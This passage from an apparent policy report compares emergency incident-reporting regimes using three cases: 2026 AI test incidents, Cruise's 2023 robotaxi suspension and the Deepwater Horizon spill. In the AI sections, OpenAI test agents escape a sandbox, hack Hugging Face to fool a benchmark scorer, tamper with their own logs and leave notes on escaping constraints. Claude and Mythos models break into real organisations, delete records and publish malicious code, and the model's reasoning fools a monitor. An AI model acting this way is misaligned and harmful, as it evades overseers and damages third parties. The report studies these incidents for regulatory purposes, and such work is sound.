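Maldonado proposes borrowing a procedure from software security. The government would tell the developer about the jailbreak in confidence, and the developer would have a set time to repair its safeguards and verify the repair. Regulators would escalate only if that failed, and they would start with measures short of a full shutdown, such as blocking one kind of output or limiting the strongest models to vetted users. Maldonado takes the return of Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations as proof that narrower options existed all along. That is a little unfair to the officials on June 12, who had no such list yet, but they could have asked for one before cutting off Glasswing's defenders.

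A written notice would have settled most of the dispute over who refused what. It would also have given Anthropic the evidence several hours, and perhaps days, before it had to respond. The objection, which the export lawyers raised, is that the flaw stays open while the developer works on a repair.

A rough calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that the jailbreak gives attackers something new, *h* the chance that, if so, someone does serious harm with it before the repair is ready, *L* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of switching the model off in the meantime. Leaving it on is better on average when

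p × h × L < C.

With invented values of 20% for *p* and 5% for *h*, the harm would have to be 100 times the cost of the shutdown to justify an immediate order. If the technique is already circulating and *h* is 50%, the harm need only be 10 times the cost. The information needed to estimate these numbers is held by different people, and in June nobody had put it together. Comparison with other models establishes *p*. The developer's usage logs and information from the intelligence agencies help estimate *h*, and customers know most about *C*.

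Confidentiality is supposed to keep *h* low, but it was already breaking down in this case. Officials told Fox Business that five companies besides Amazon had found the workaround. Maldonado would also let the government skip the repair period when there is a credible risk of catastrophic harm. That exception is sensible, but the two sides disagreed about whether such a risk existed. To address this, she would require the government to show, before restricting a model, that the capability isn't already available in foreign systems or in models whose weights anyone can download. According to Anthropic's results, Kimi K2.7 already had the capability, which alone would have made the June order fail that test.

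Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them, and alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The reports would stay secret for a limited period while developers work on repairs. The proposal is modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. If a clearinghouse had existed for AI, Amazon could have sent its report there on June 11, and other developers could quickly have said whether their models did the same thing.

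Such a system depends on people being willing to report. Anthropic has opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers who use it need not sign a confidentiality agreement and may publish once they have agreed the timing. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks is still closed, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the difference reflects outside pressure more than the severity of the danger. Developers also have reasons to withhold information. A record of a known flaw can help someone suing them, and Maldonado warns that companies may be less open about vulnerabilities if they see such openness lead to a recall.

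## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's test agents and how the facts reached government

In July 2026, a month after Amazon warned officials about Fable 5, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. An *agent* is a model that works through a long task on its own, using software tools. OpenAI had the logs, but nobody there had pieced them together, and it took the company about a week to realise what had happened. Until then, Hugging Face had the best account of the break-in.

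### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running its models through ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) later explained that it had switched off its usual classifiers to measure the most the models could do. The test environment was supposed to have no open internet access, but the agents found a previously unknown flaw in software inside it, got online and broke into Hugging Face. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, now a public product, and a more capable research prototype, which carried out most of the intrusion.

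OpenAI later asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. The groups found that 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

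METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to get the answers, as OpenAI had said on July 21. They found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task, but saw a risk that the scorer would notice they hadn't obtained it legitimately. The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions. This account is worse for a regulator than OpenAI's, because a developer would rely on those logs to answer questions about an incident.

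### Who found out first

OpenAI had several chances to catch this earlier. Its agents first got onto the internet without permission on May 26, according to congressman Greg Casar (2026), who has pressed the company for details. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, and it also continued after another alert on July 5. The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13.

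Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained many real attack commands. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible or who was running it.

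OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 one of OpenAI's internal tools flagged unusual activity. On July 20 the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on July 21 it said so publicly. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

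In its July 21 post, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate, but the post left out that the victim had publicly described the attack three days before OpenAI's alert. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported the delay in detection on July 25, citing people familiar with the investigation. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story had "several inaccuracies" but did not name them. A month later, OpenAI's technical report confirmed that the company had been unaware of the activity for a week.

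Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline, which Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates to July 27 and Forlini to July 29. The list of victims also grew. On July 28 the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the agents had hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI said the same day that the agents had got into four accounts on four other services. By September 25 it had notified dozens of third parties about its models' behaviour during training and testing, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Some of those notices concern lesser matters, such as agents posting clutter on public wikis, so that count isn't directly comparable with the four accounts.

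### When each government body heard

| Government body | When it knew | How it heard |
|---|---|---|
| US law enforcement | By July 16 | Hugging Face reported the break-in, without knowing the source |
| European Commission | Before OpenAI's July 21 announcement | OpenAI told it directly |
| Michael Kratsios, the US president's top technology adviser | By July 23 | A briefing |
| Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee | July 21 or after | OpenAI's public announcement; they asked for a briefing on July 31 |

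Reuters names the FBI as the agency that Hugging Face called and says the call came before OpenAI got in touch about its own role. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, 2026) quotes an official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before going public. OpenAI found the evidence only on July 20, so it must have told the Commission within about a day.

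It is less clear when and how the US government learned of the incident. *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a White House official said on July 23 that Kratsios had been briefed, so the briefing happened no later than that day. Casar, a member of Congress, asked OpenAI on August 10 whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency. By his account, the company's August 31 reply named none. OpenAI may well have told someone in government, and someone must have briefed Kratsios, but six weeks after the incident Casar still could not find out whom OpenAI had told, if anyone.

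In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. MeriTalk cites newspaper reports that wider activity by OpenAI's agents affected the Education Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Commerce Department, which had restricted Anthropic's models in June.

At the time, the White House was drafting a framework for overseeing the most powerful models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models cause before release. The White House planned to keep the framework private, and the companies it had consulted were working largely from memory.

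### Intrusions at Anthropic that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23, and by the next day staff had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to hack a fictional target. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises.

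The earliest of these intrusions dated from April. Anthropic notified the victims on July 27, and neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim knew a good deal while the developer knew nothing, but in these intrusions the developer, contractor and victims were all unaware for up to three months. An agency could have sent any of them a formal demand for information in May and received an honest answer that nothing had happened.

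The first search also missed a fourth intrusion, from January, which Anthropic reported on September 9. Staff had come across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

By September Anthropic had also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. After a closer look, Anthropic concluded that Claude had leaned towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and had acted recklessly. The July post had mentioned access to a database with several hundred rows of real data, and the September summary added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

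Anthropic says the first analysis was weaker because it wanted to disclose quickly. That seems a fair trade-off, because an early account that the company later corrects is more useful than a polished one in September. But a regulator who closed the case in August would have relied on the wrong explanation.

Better monitoring will only partly solve the problem. When Anthropic tried several new monitors on the old transcripts, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Mythos 5 had reasoned that the setting was simulated, and the monitor accepted that reasoning.

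### Running the break-in through each reporting deadline

Several laws and bills would make developers report serious incidents to government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the fixed deadlines that Kwon and Casper describe. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The EU Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for meeting that duty, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

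Two bills appeared in Congress within days of OpenAI's announcement. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models, would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would give a developer 72 hours to report after learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours of discovering it. The 24-hour rule probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which put data at risk rather than lives.

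The table gives the deadline each rule would have set for OpenAI to inform an agency, assuming the rule was in force and covered the incident. One column counts from July 20, when OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role. The other counts from June 27, assuming the alarm that day was enough to start the clock.

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline counted from June 27 | Deadline counted from July 20 |
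|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | July 12 | August 4 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | June 30 | July 23 |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | July 2 | July 25 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | July 12 | August 4 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | June 30 | July 23 |

In this case, the event that starts a reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length. Every date in the last column falls after July 21, when the news was public on OpenAI's website. Faster detection alone would not have changed much. If OpenAI had detected the intrusion as soon as it began on July 11, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 14, the day after the intrusion ended. A report on June 30, as in the June column, would have reached an agency 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

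Under existing state laws, the June alarm would almost certainly not have triggered mandatory reporting, and even the July break-in might not have. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met all of these conditions.

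In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports of tampered logs make deception much easier to argue, though the condition about catastrophic risk is still hard to meet. The best evidence that OpenAI might have owed the states a report came from an investigation that finished five weeks after its announcement. Arnold and Llerena object to this kind of circularity, in which the legal definitions require in advance the information a report is meant to produce.

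The FRONTIER Act has a wider definition. "Loss of control" of a frontier model would count even if nobody came to harm, and the bill does not define the phrase. A regulator could argue that agents moving through OpenAI's network in June met it. But on June 27 OpenAI would have decided whether to report, and staff who saw no need to stop the test would probably not have reported it to the Commerce Department as a loss of control. The "reasonable belief" standard would let the government penalise that judgement later, by up to $1 million a day. That gives companies a reason to report when in doubt, but a later penalty would not have helped an official that week.

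An agency that received every weak signal would be overwhelmed. When Anthropic scanned its 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, the first pass flagged 9.2 million, and a second review found only the same four incidents. Arnold and Llerena suggest short, simple reports for a broad class of surprising events, with periodic and anonymised summaries for the less urgent ones, and heavier duties for only a narrow class. For an incident still in progress, they suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the company has the incident under control.

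### What a report gives an official who has hours

On July 17, an official who wanted to stop the attacker would not have known whom to order. Hugging Face could describe the intrusion in detail, but it thought the model might be a jailbroken commercial one or one that somebody had downloaded. An emergency order can do something about a commercial model, since a company controls the servers, but very little about a downloaded one. OpenAI's report would have identified the company to call and the model to ask about, which is probably the most valuable thing an incident report can do when time is short.

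It would have told the official little else. A report under the FRONTIER Act would have to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, plus anything later regulations add. Arnold and Llerena say existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. They list what an official would want to know, including how strong the test environment was, what instructions the models had, how long the company took to regain control and whether any harm is continuing.

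The last of these would have mattered most in July. On July 19, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. They gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. OpenAI's first announcement, two days later, did not mention this. A report written that week might also have omitted it, and an official who read that report would have thought the incident had ended by July 13.

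OpenAI also had reasons to sound reassuring. According to Axios, it was seeking government approval to release its most powerful model, and Reuters reports that it was preparing for a possible stock market listing. On July 28 it said it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. These were the obvious steps for an official to order, and OpenAI had apparently taken them without being asked. But this was the company's own account, and a report to an agency would have relied on the same account.

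An early report is more useful for helping an official decide what to ask for next. If an agency had known on July 20 that OpenAI was involved, it could have told the company to preserve its logs, asked who else the agents had reached, and warned those people. It could also have asked every other developer the same questions. Anthropic began looking only because it had read OpenAI's post, and it found three intrusions within two days.

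### Employees, cloud companies and outside researchers

Some of the information came from people inside OpenAI. Reuters' sources said on July 25 that an agent had left notes explaining how later agents could escape the company's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. OpenAI described the message board publicly in August. Casar wrote in September that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied the claim about the monitoring systems. An agency in direct contact with those employees could have learned of both claims in July and investigated the one about monitoring.

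California's SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks from retaliation if they tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission has launched a tool for tech workers to report illegal conduct confidentially. Both depend on someone recognising a problem. The staff who handled the June 27 alarm had seen the evidence and thought it minor, so a whistleblower channel would not have helped unless a colleague disagreed with them. The Commission's tool is also poorly suited to reporting a worrying test result that breaks no law.

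Cloud companies and other hosts can supply the time of an incident and a trail of activity, but the developer's logs are still needed to connect these to a model. Modal's technology chief could confirm the attack on a customer while OpenAI was still referring to four unnamed services. PyPI, the public library to which Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious code, automatically removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Nothing showed that an AI model in a safety test had written the package. Under the FRONTIER Act, members of the public could also file confidential incident reports, which would give a victim like Hugging Face somewhere besides the police to send its evidence. Commerce would have to review reports from developers but would not have to review those from anyone else.

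Outside researchers have found incidents that companies had not announced. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. Reuters reported this based on a research publication and two people familiar with the episode, according to PYMNTS. The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay or filed after the researchers had discovered the incident.

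Government testers can also learn of an incident before the developer does, when they run the test themselves. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing.

METR and Redwood had the closest look at OpenAI's records, and their work corrected the company's account of why the agents attacked. Casar complained that OpenAI had picked the investigators, given them only six days of supervised access and kept them from looking past July 13, which excluded the break-in at OpenAI itself. METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent. These assessments can both be right, since no law obliged OpenAI to let anyone in. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is more generous. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers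 transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and leaves employees free to share confidential information.

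## California's 2023 suspension of Cruise's driverless cars

California's October 2023 suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis was an earlier emergency order against an AI system already in public use. The public record is fuller than for the 2026 cases because Cruise published its lawyers' investigation and three government bodies later penalised the company. Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ran the taxis in San Francisco and needed driving permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and a passenger permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). It also had to report crashes to NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator.

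Much of what follows comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm represented both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

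### The crash

At about 9:29pm on October 2, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked too late and ran over her. It stopped for a moment, then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to errors in the car's software and map. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman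 either, but an alert one would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

### What Cruise knew the next morning

At 3:45am, Cruise's director of systems integrity posted in a company chat channel with 77 employees that the car had apparently moved with the woman beneath it. He had worked this out from data sent to the company's remote-assistance centre. The complete video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, had been available since 2:14am, but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28am, when the rest of the car's data had uploaded. More than 100 people attended a 6am meeting where the dragging was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45am.

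The leaders were mostly worried about the press. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Executives decided not to update the company's first public statement, which they had written before they knew about the dragging. Staff kept telling journalists well into the afternoon that the car had stopped completely immediately after the impact. One employee wrote that leadership was leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

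### What each agency saw and heard

Cruise planned to play the complete video in its briefings and wait for questions. The director of systems integrity played it from his home computer, which had a poor internet connection.

| Agency | First briefing on October 3 | Did Cruise mention the dragging? | When the agency got the complete video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video call at 10:30am; the video cut out | No | October 3, 1:40pm |
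| DMV, with the highway patrol | Meeting at 11:30am; the two sides disagree about what played | No | October 13 |
| CPUC | Phone call at about 12:30pm; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | No | October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Video call at 3:30pm; the video played without trouble | Yes, when officials asked | Watched it on October 3 |

Before the NHTSA call, a Cruise lawyer described the car's second movement as the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case anybody asked about it. Nobody did, because the officials never saw that part of the video. When the conversation turned to how rescuers had freed the woman, someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Cruise's employees did not mention that the car had done this, and they disagree about whether their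 colleague or an NHTSA official made the remark first.

Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the agency requested "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form. A paralegal drafted the report and later told the investigators that he hadn't known about the dragging. He sent the draft to lawyers who had been on the NHTSA call, but the final version still omitted the dragging. He then filed the ten-day update without any lawyer checking it, and reported nothing new.

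According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that officials saw at their meeting ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who remembered the meeting said Cruise had played the complete version, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the computer couldn't determine which version was played. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the complete video, but that the bad connection may well have kept the officials from seeing the dragging. Nobody from Cruise told them about it.

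In a declaration published by the CPUC (2023), the agency analyst who took Cruise's phone call swore that Cruise told her the car had stopped immediately and did not offer her any video. Cruise's representative says he did offer it, and company messages from before the dispute support him.

Only the city officials saw the video play properly, and they noticed the movement immediately. They had it replayed as many as half a dozen times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise's staff said it was.

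### Three weeks from the crash to the order

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. On October 10 it asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the collision. On October 13 Cruise instead showed a nine-minute video from six cameras, omitting footage from the low front cameras that showed the dragging most clearly. Officials asked where the nine-camera version was, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day. Three days later officials accused Cruise of misleading them, and a highway patrol official said they felt they had been "punked".

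On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, effective immediately. Its reasons were that the car's behaviour suggested Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was hurt, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not disclosing the second movement. The DMV wrote that this omission "hinders the ability of the department to effectively and timely evaluate" the cars' safety.

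The incomplete account probably explains about half the delay. The DMV could have had the complete video on October 3 but received it 10 days later, and then took another 11 days to act. NHTSA had the video within a day of the crash but did not open its investigation until October 16.

Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road throughout. On October 3, its engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it because they considered the crash an extremely rare event. The DMV's director was at Cruise's offices that day for a meeting originally scheduled to discuss expanding the fleet. He was considering whether to allow more of the cars without knowing what one had done in the crash.

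The permit system made it easier to decide what to order. The DMV could stop driverless operation while letting Cruise continue testing with a safety driver, as GM Authority's *California Suspends GM's Cruise Driverless Operations In San Francisco* (2023) reports. Officials did not have to invent a narrower remedy in a hurry, as the Commerce Department would have had to do with Anthropic in June 2026. But the DMV's authority applied only in California, and Cruise itself decided a few days later to pause driverless service everywhere else.

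Compliance was also much easier to check than it would be for an AI model. A taxi with nobody at the wheel is easy to spot, and the order allowed police to impound any car that Cruise operated under a suspended permit.

### What Cruise had to prove before driving again

The suspension had no end date. Before the DMV would lift it, Cruise had to answer a list of questions and show that it had corrected the problems. The DMV wanted an analysis of the cause, the changes Cruise had made, a demonstration of how it had tested them, and everything it had given NHTSA. It also asked why Cruise had not initially shared "complete and unedited incident data" and what it had changed to prevent a repeat. Cruise could request a hearing, which the DMV had to hold within 21 days, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. In 2026, Anthropic got neither a public list of conditions nor a right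 to a hearing.

On November 2 Cruise filed a recall of the driving systems in 950 cars. It told NHTSA that a software update would have kept the car stationary after the October crash, and that it would install the update before resuming driverless service. Exponent independently examined the cause, but it relied on data from Cruise that it could not guarantee was accurate or complete, and it was not asked to assess Cruise's wider safety systems.

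San Francisco's transport agency asked the CPUC for an independent investigation. The commission declined and relied on the report that Cruise had paid for, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024). Closer federal supervision came almost a year after the crash, when NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 required Cruise to report every 90 days on its software updates, known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. NHTSA's separate investigation into whether the cars had a safety defect was still open.

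Cruise's passenger permit was still suspended in June 2024, with no date for its return, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*. That autumn the company was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas, as CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reports. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work.

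### The price of leaving it out

| Who imposed it | When | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days, at $7,500 a day |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Leaving the dragging out of two crash reports |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 | Giving NHTSA a false record |

IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* reports that the CPUC's penalty was the most state law allowed and that Cruise had first offered $75,000. The three penalties add up to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that SFist reports Cruise paid the injured woman. Losing the permits probably hurt the company much more. Within two months of the suspension, Cruise announced it would cut 24% of its workforce.

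### Concealment or mistakes

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. The strongest evidence against an intent to mislead is that Cruise sent NHTSA the complete video less than three hours after the call and showed it to city officials that afternoon. Any of those officials could have told the DMV about the dragging, so Cruise is unlikely to have shared the video with them if it was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. Cruise also later added missing details to its reports on four minor crashes, which suggests that it habitually wrote reports with too little detail.

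But some of the evidence is hard to explain as confusion alone. After the NHTSA call, staff marked the prepared question about the car's movement as "[Not discussed]", so they knew it had not come up. A Cruise lawyer who had been on the call told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Employees also recalled hearing that a colleague at the DMV meeting was relieved that officials had missed the dragging, though some of these accounts are second-hand.

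A year later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion. However, the charge concerned the written report, not the meetings. Cruise accepted it in a deal that let the company avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions for three years, and no court ruled on anyone's intent.

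Cruise probably did not set out to hide the dragging, but some of its staff seem to have been content not to bring it up once regulators had missed it. The effect on the DMV was much the same as concealment, because its officials thought they had already seen the crash and had no reason to treat Cruise's silence as a sign of bad news.

### Would a duty to hand over raw data have helped?

Under the federal rules at the time, a company had to report a crash like this one within a day, update the report on the tenth day, and file again the month after it learned anything important. The state laws on AI incidents allow more time. Since June 2025, NHTSA has given companies five days to report the most serious crashes involving driverless cars. The federal report includes a written narrative, and NHTSA had to request Cruise's video separately. California's crash form also had a narrative, but Cruise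 decided that the form applied only to cars on testing permits. The car that dragged the woman was running under a commercial permit, so Cruise did not file the form.

If Cruise had been required to upload the complete video at once, the DMV would probably have learned about the dragging on October 3. If officials had then taken the same 11 days to act, they would have issued the order on October 14 instead of October 24. But they might not have issued it at all, because half of their case was that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. NHTSA, which did have the video, opened an investigation but did not take the cars off the road.

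The duty would have to define raw data carefully. Within hours of the crash, Cruise had versions of the video lasting 4, 12, 14, 21 and 45 seconds, and the DMV received the wrong camera angles even after making a specific request. The video also couldn't show why the car had moved. To find out, investigators needed the software's records of its estimates of the woman's position, and engineers who could interpret them.

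Raw data works best alongside a written account, because officials can check one against the other. NHTSA discovered that Cruise's reports were incomplete by watching the video it had requested, and it could penalise the company because the reports were in writing. Officials can easily check a 45-second video against a report, but an agency that received, without a summary, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in 2026 would have to rely on the developer to know where to look.

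## The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, where government scientists checked the company's data

On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the Deepwater Horizon rig above it caught fire and sank. Oil kept escaping until BP closed the well on July 15. The spill did not involve AI, but it is relevant because the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill documented how a government without its own expertise made urgent technical decisions about equipment that only the company understood. Most of the details below come from two draft papers by the commission's staff, *Stopping the Spill* and *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*.

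The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, had at most five people in Houston, where BP was running the repair effort. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the daily engineering meetings on his schedule. Another thought the industry had ten times the agency's expertise. When senior officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company. MMS looked for safety hazards in BP's plans but did not try to judge whether the plans would work.

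### How much oil was escaping

On April 24 the Coast Guard and BP said that up to 1,000 barrels a day were leaking. The figure apparently came from BP, without supporting documents. Four days later the Coast Guard raised it to 5,000, which seems to have come from a one-page email that nobody had requested. Its author, a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), had watched the oil leaving the broken pipe. He assumed a hole 40 centimetres wide, a speed of 15 centimetres a second and a mixture that was half oil and half gas and other material. That gives

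π × (0.2 m)² × 0.15 m/s × 86,400 s/day × 6.29 barrels/m³ × 0.5 ≈ 5,100 barrels a day.

He thought the oil could be moving at anywhere from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, which would put the flow between about 2,400 and 10,200 barrels a day. He also left out a second leak. He called the estimate very rough and sent it to warn officials that 1,000 barrels a day was much too low, but 5,000 remained the official figure for a month.

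Outside scientists estimated the flow more accurately with less data. Two of them multiplied the area of the slick by its likely thickness, a method that is unreliable for large spills. On May 12 BP released 30 seconds of underwater video, and within a day three more scientists had used it to estimate the flow. Steven Wereley of Purdue University used software that tracks the billows in a plume from frame to frame. Timothy Crone of Columbia University compared how the brightness changed at two points along the plume, and Eugene Chiang of the University of California, Berkeley, used the angle at which the plume rose. BP told National Public Radio that nobody could estimate the flow accurately.

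| Date | Who made the estimate | Barrels of oil a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24 | Coast Guard and BP | Up to 1,000 | Not disclosed |
| April 27 | John Amos, SkyTruth | 5,000–20,000 | Satellite images |
| April 28 | Coast Guard, citing NOAA | 5,000 | Speed of the oil, judged by eye |
| May 1 | Ian MacDonald, Florida State University | 26,500 | Coast Guard map of the slick |
| May 13 | Crone | 25,000–50,000 | Video of one leak, assuming half was oil |
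| May 13 | Chiang | 10,000–50,000 | The same |
| May 13 | Wereley | About 36,000 | The same |
| May 27 | Government's Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,000–25,000 | Video, aerial images and oil collected |
| June 15 | Government teams | 35,000–60,000 | Better video, sonar and pressure readings |
| August 2 | Government teams | 62,000, falling to 53,000 | Pressure readings from the new cap |

The final estimate has a margin of error of about 10% and implies a total of 4.9 million barrels. The Interior Department's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011) left that estimate unchanged.

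A good measurement might have been possible much earlier. On May 1 BP asked the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) to examine the failed equipment and measure the flow, then cancelled, saying it needed to concentrate on a containment dome. When the Coast Guard later brought WHOI in, BP at first kept WHOI's scientists off the ship, according to the institution's *Up From the Seafloor Came a Bubbling Brew*. The scientists took sonar and acoustic readings on May 31 and later refined their estimate to 59,200 barrels a day.

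The government also withheld information. By April 23 the Coast Guard and NOAA had an internal worst-case figure of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day. Officials said publicly that they were preparing for the worst case but never said what it was. Commission staff heard that the White House budget office had refused NOAA's request to publish its worst-case models. The range of 12,000 to 25,000 barrels a day published on May 27 included only lower bounds. The government did not release the upper estimates, several of which exceeded 50,000.

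### What the low figure did to the repairs

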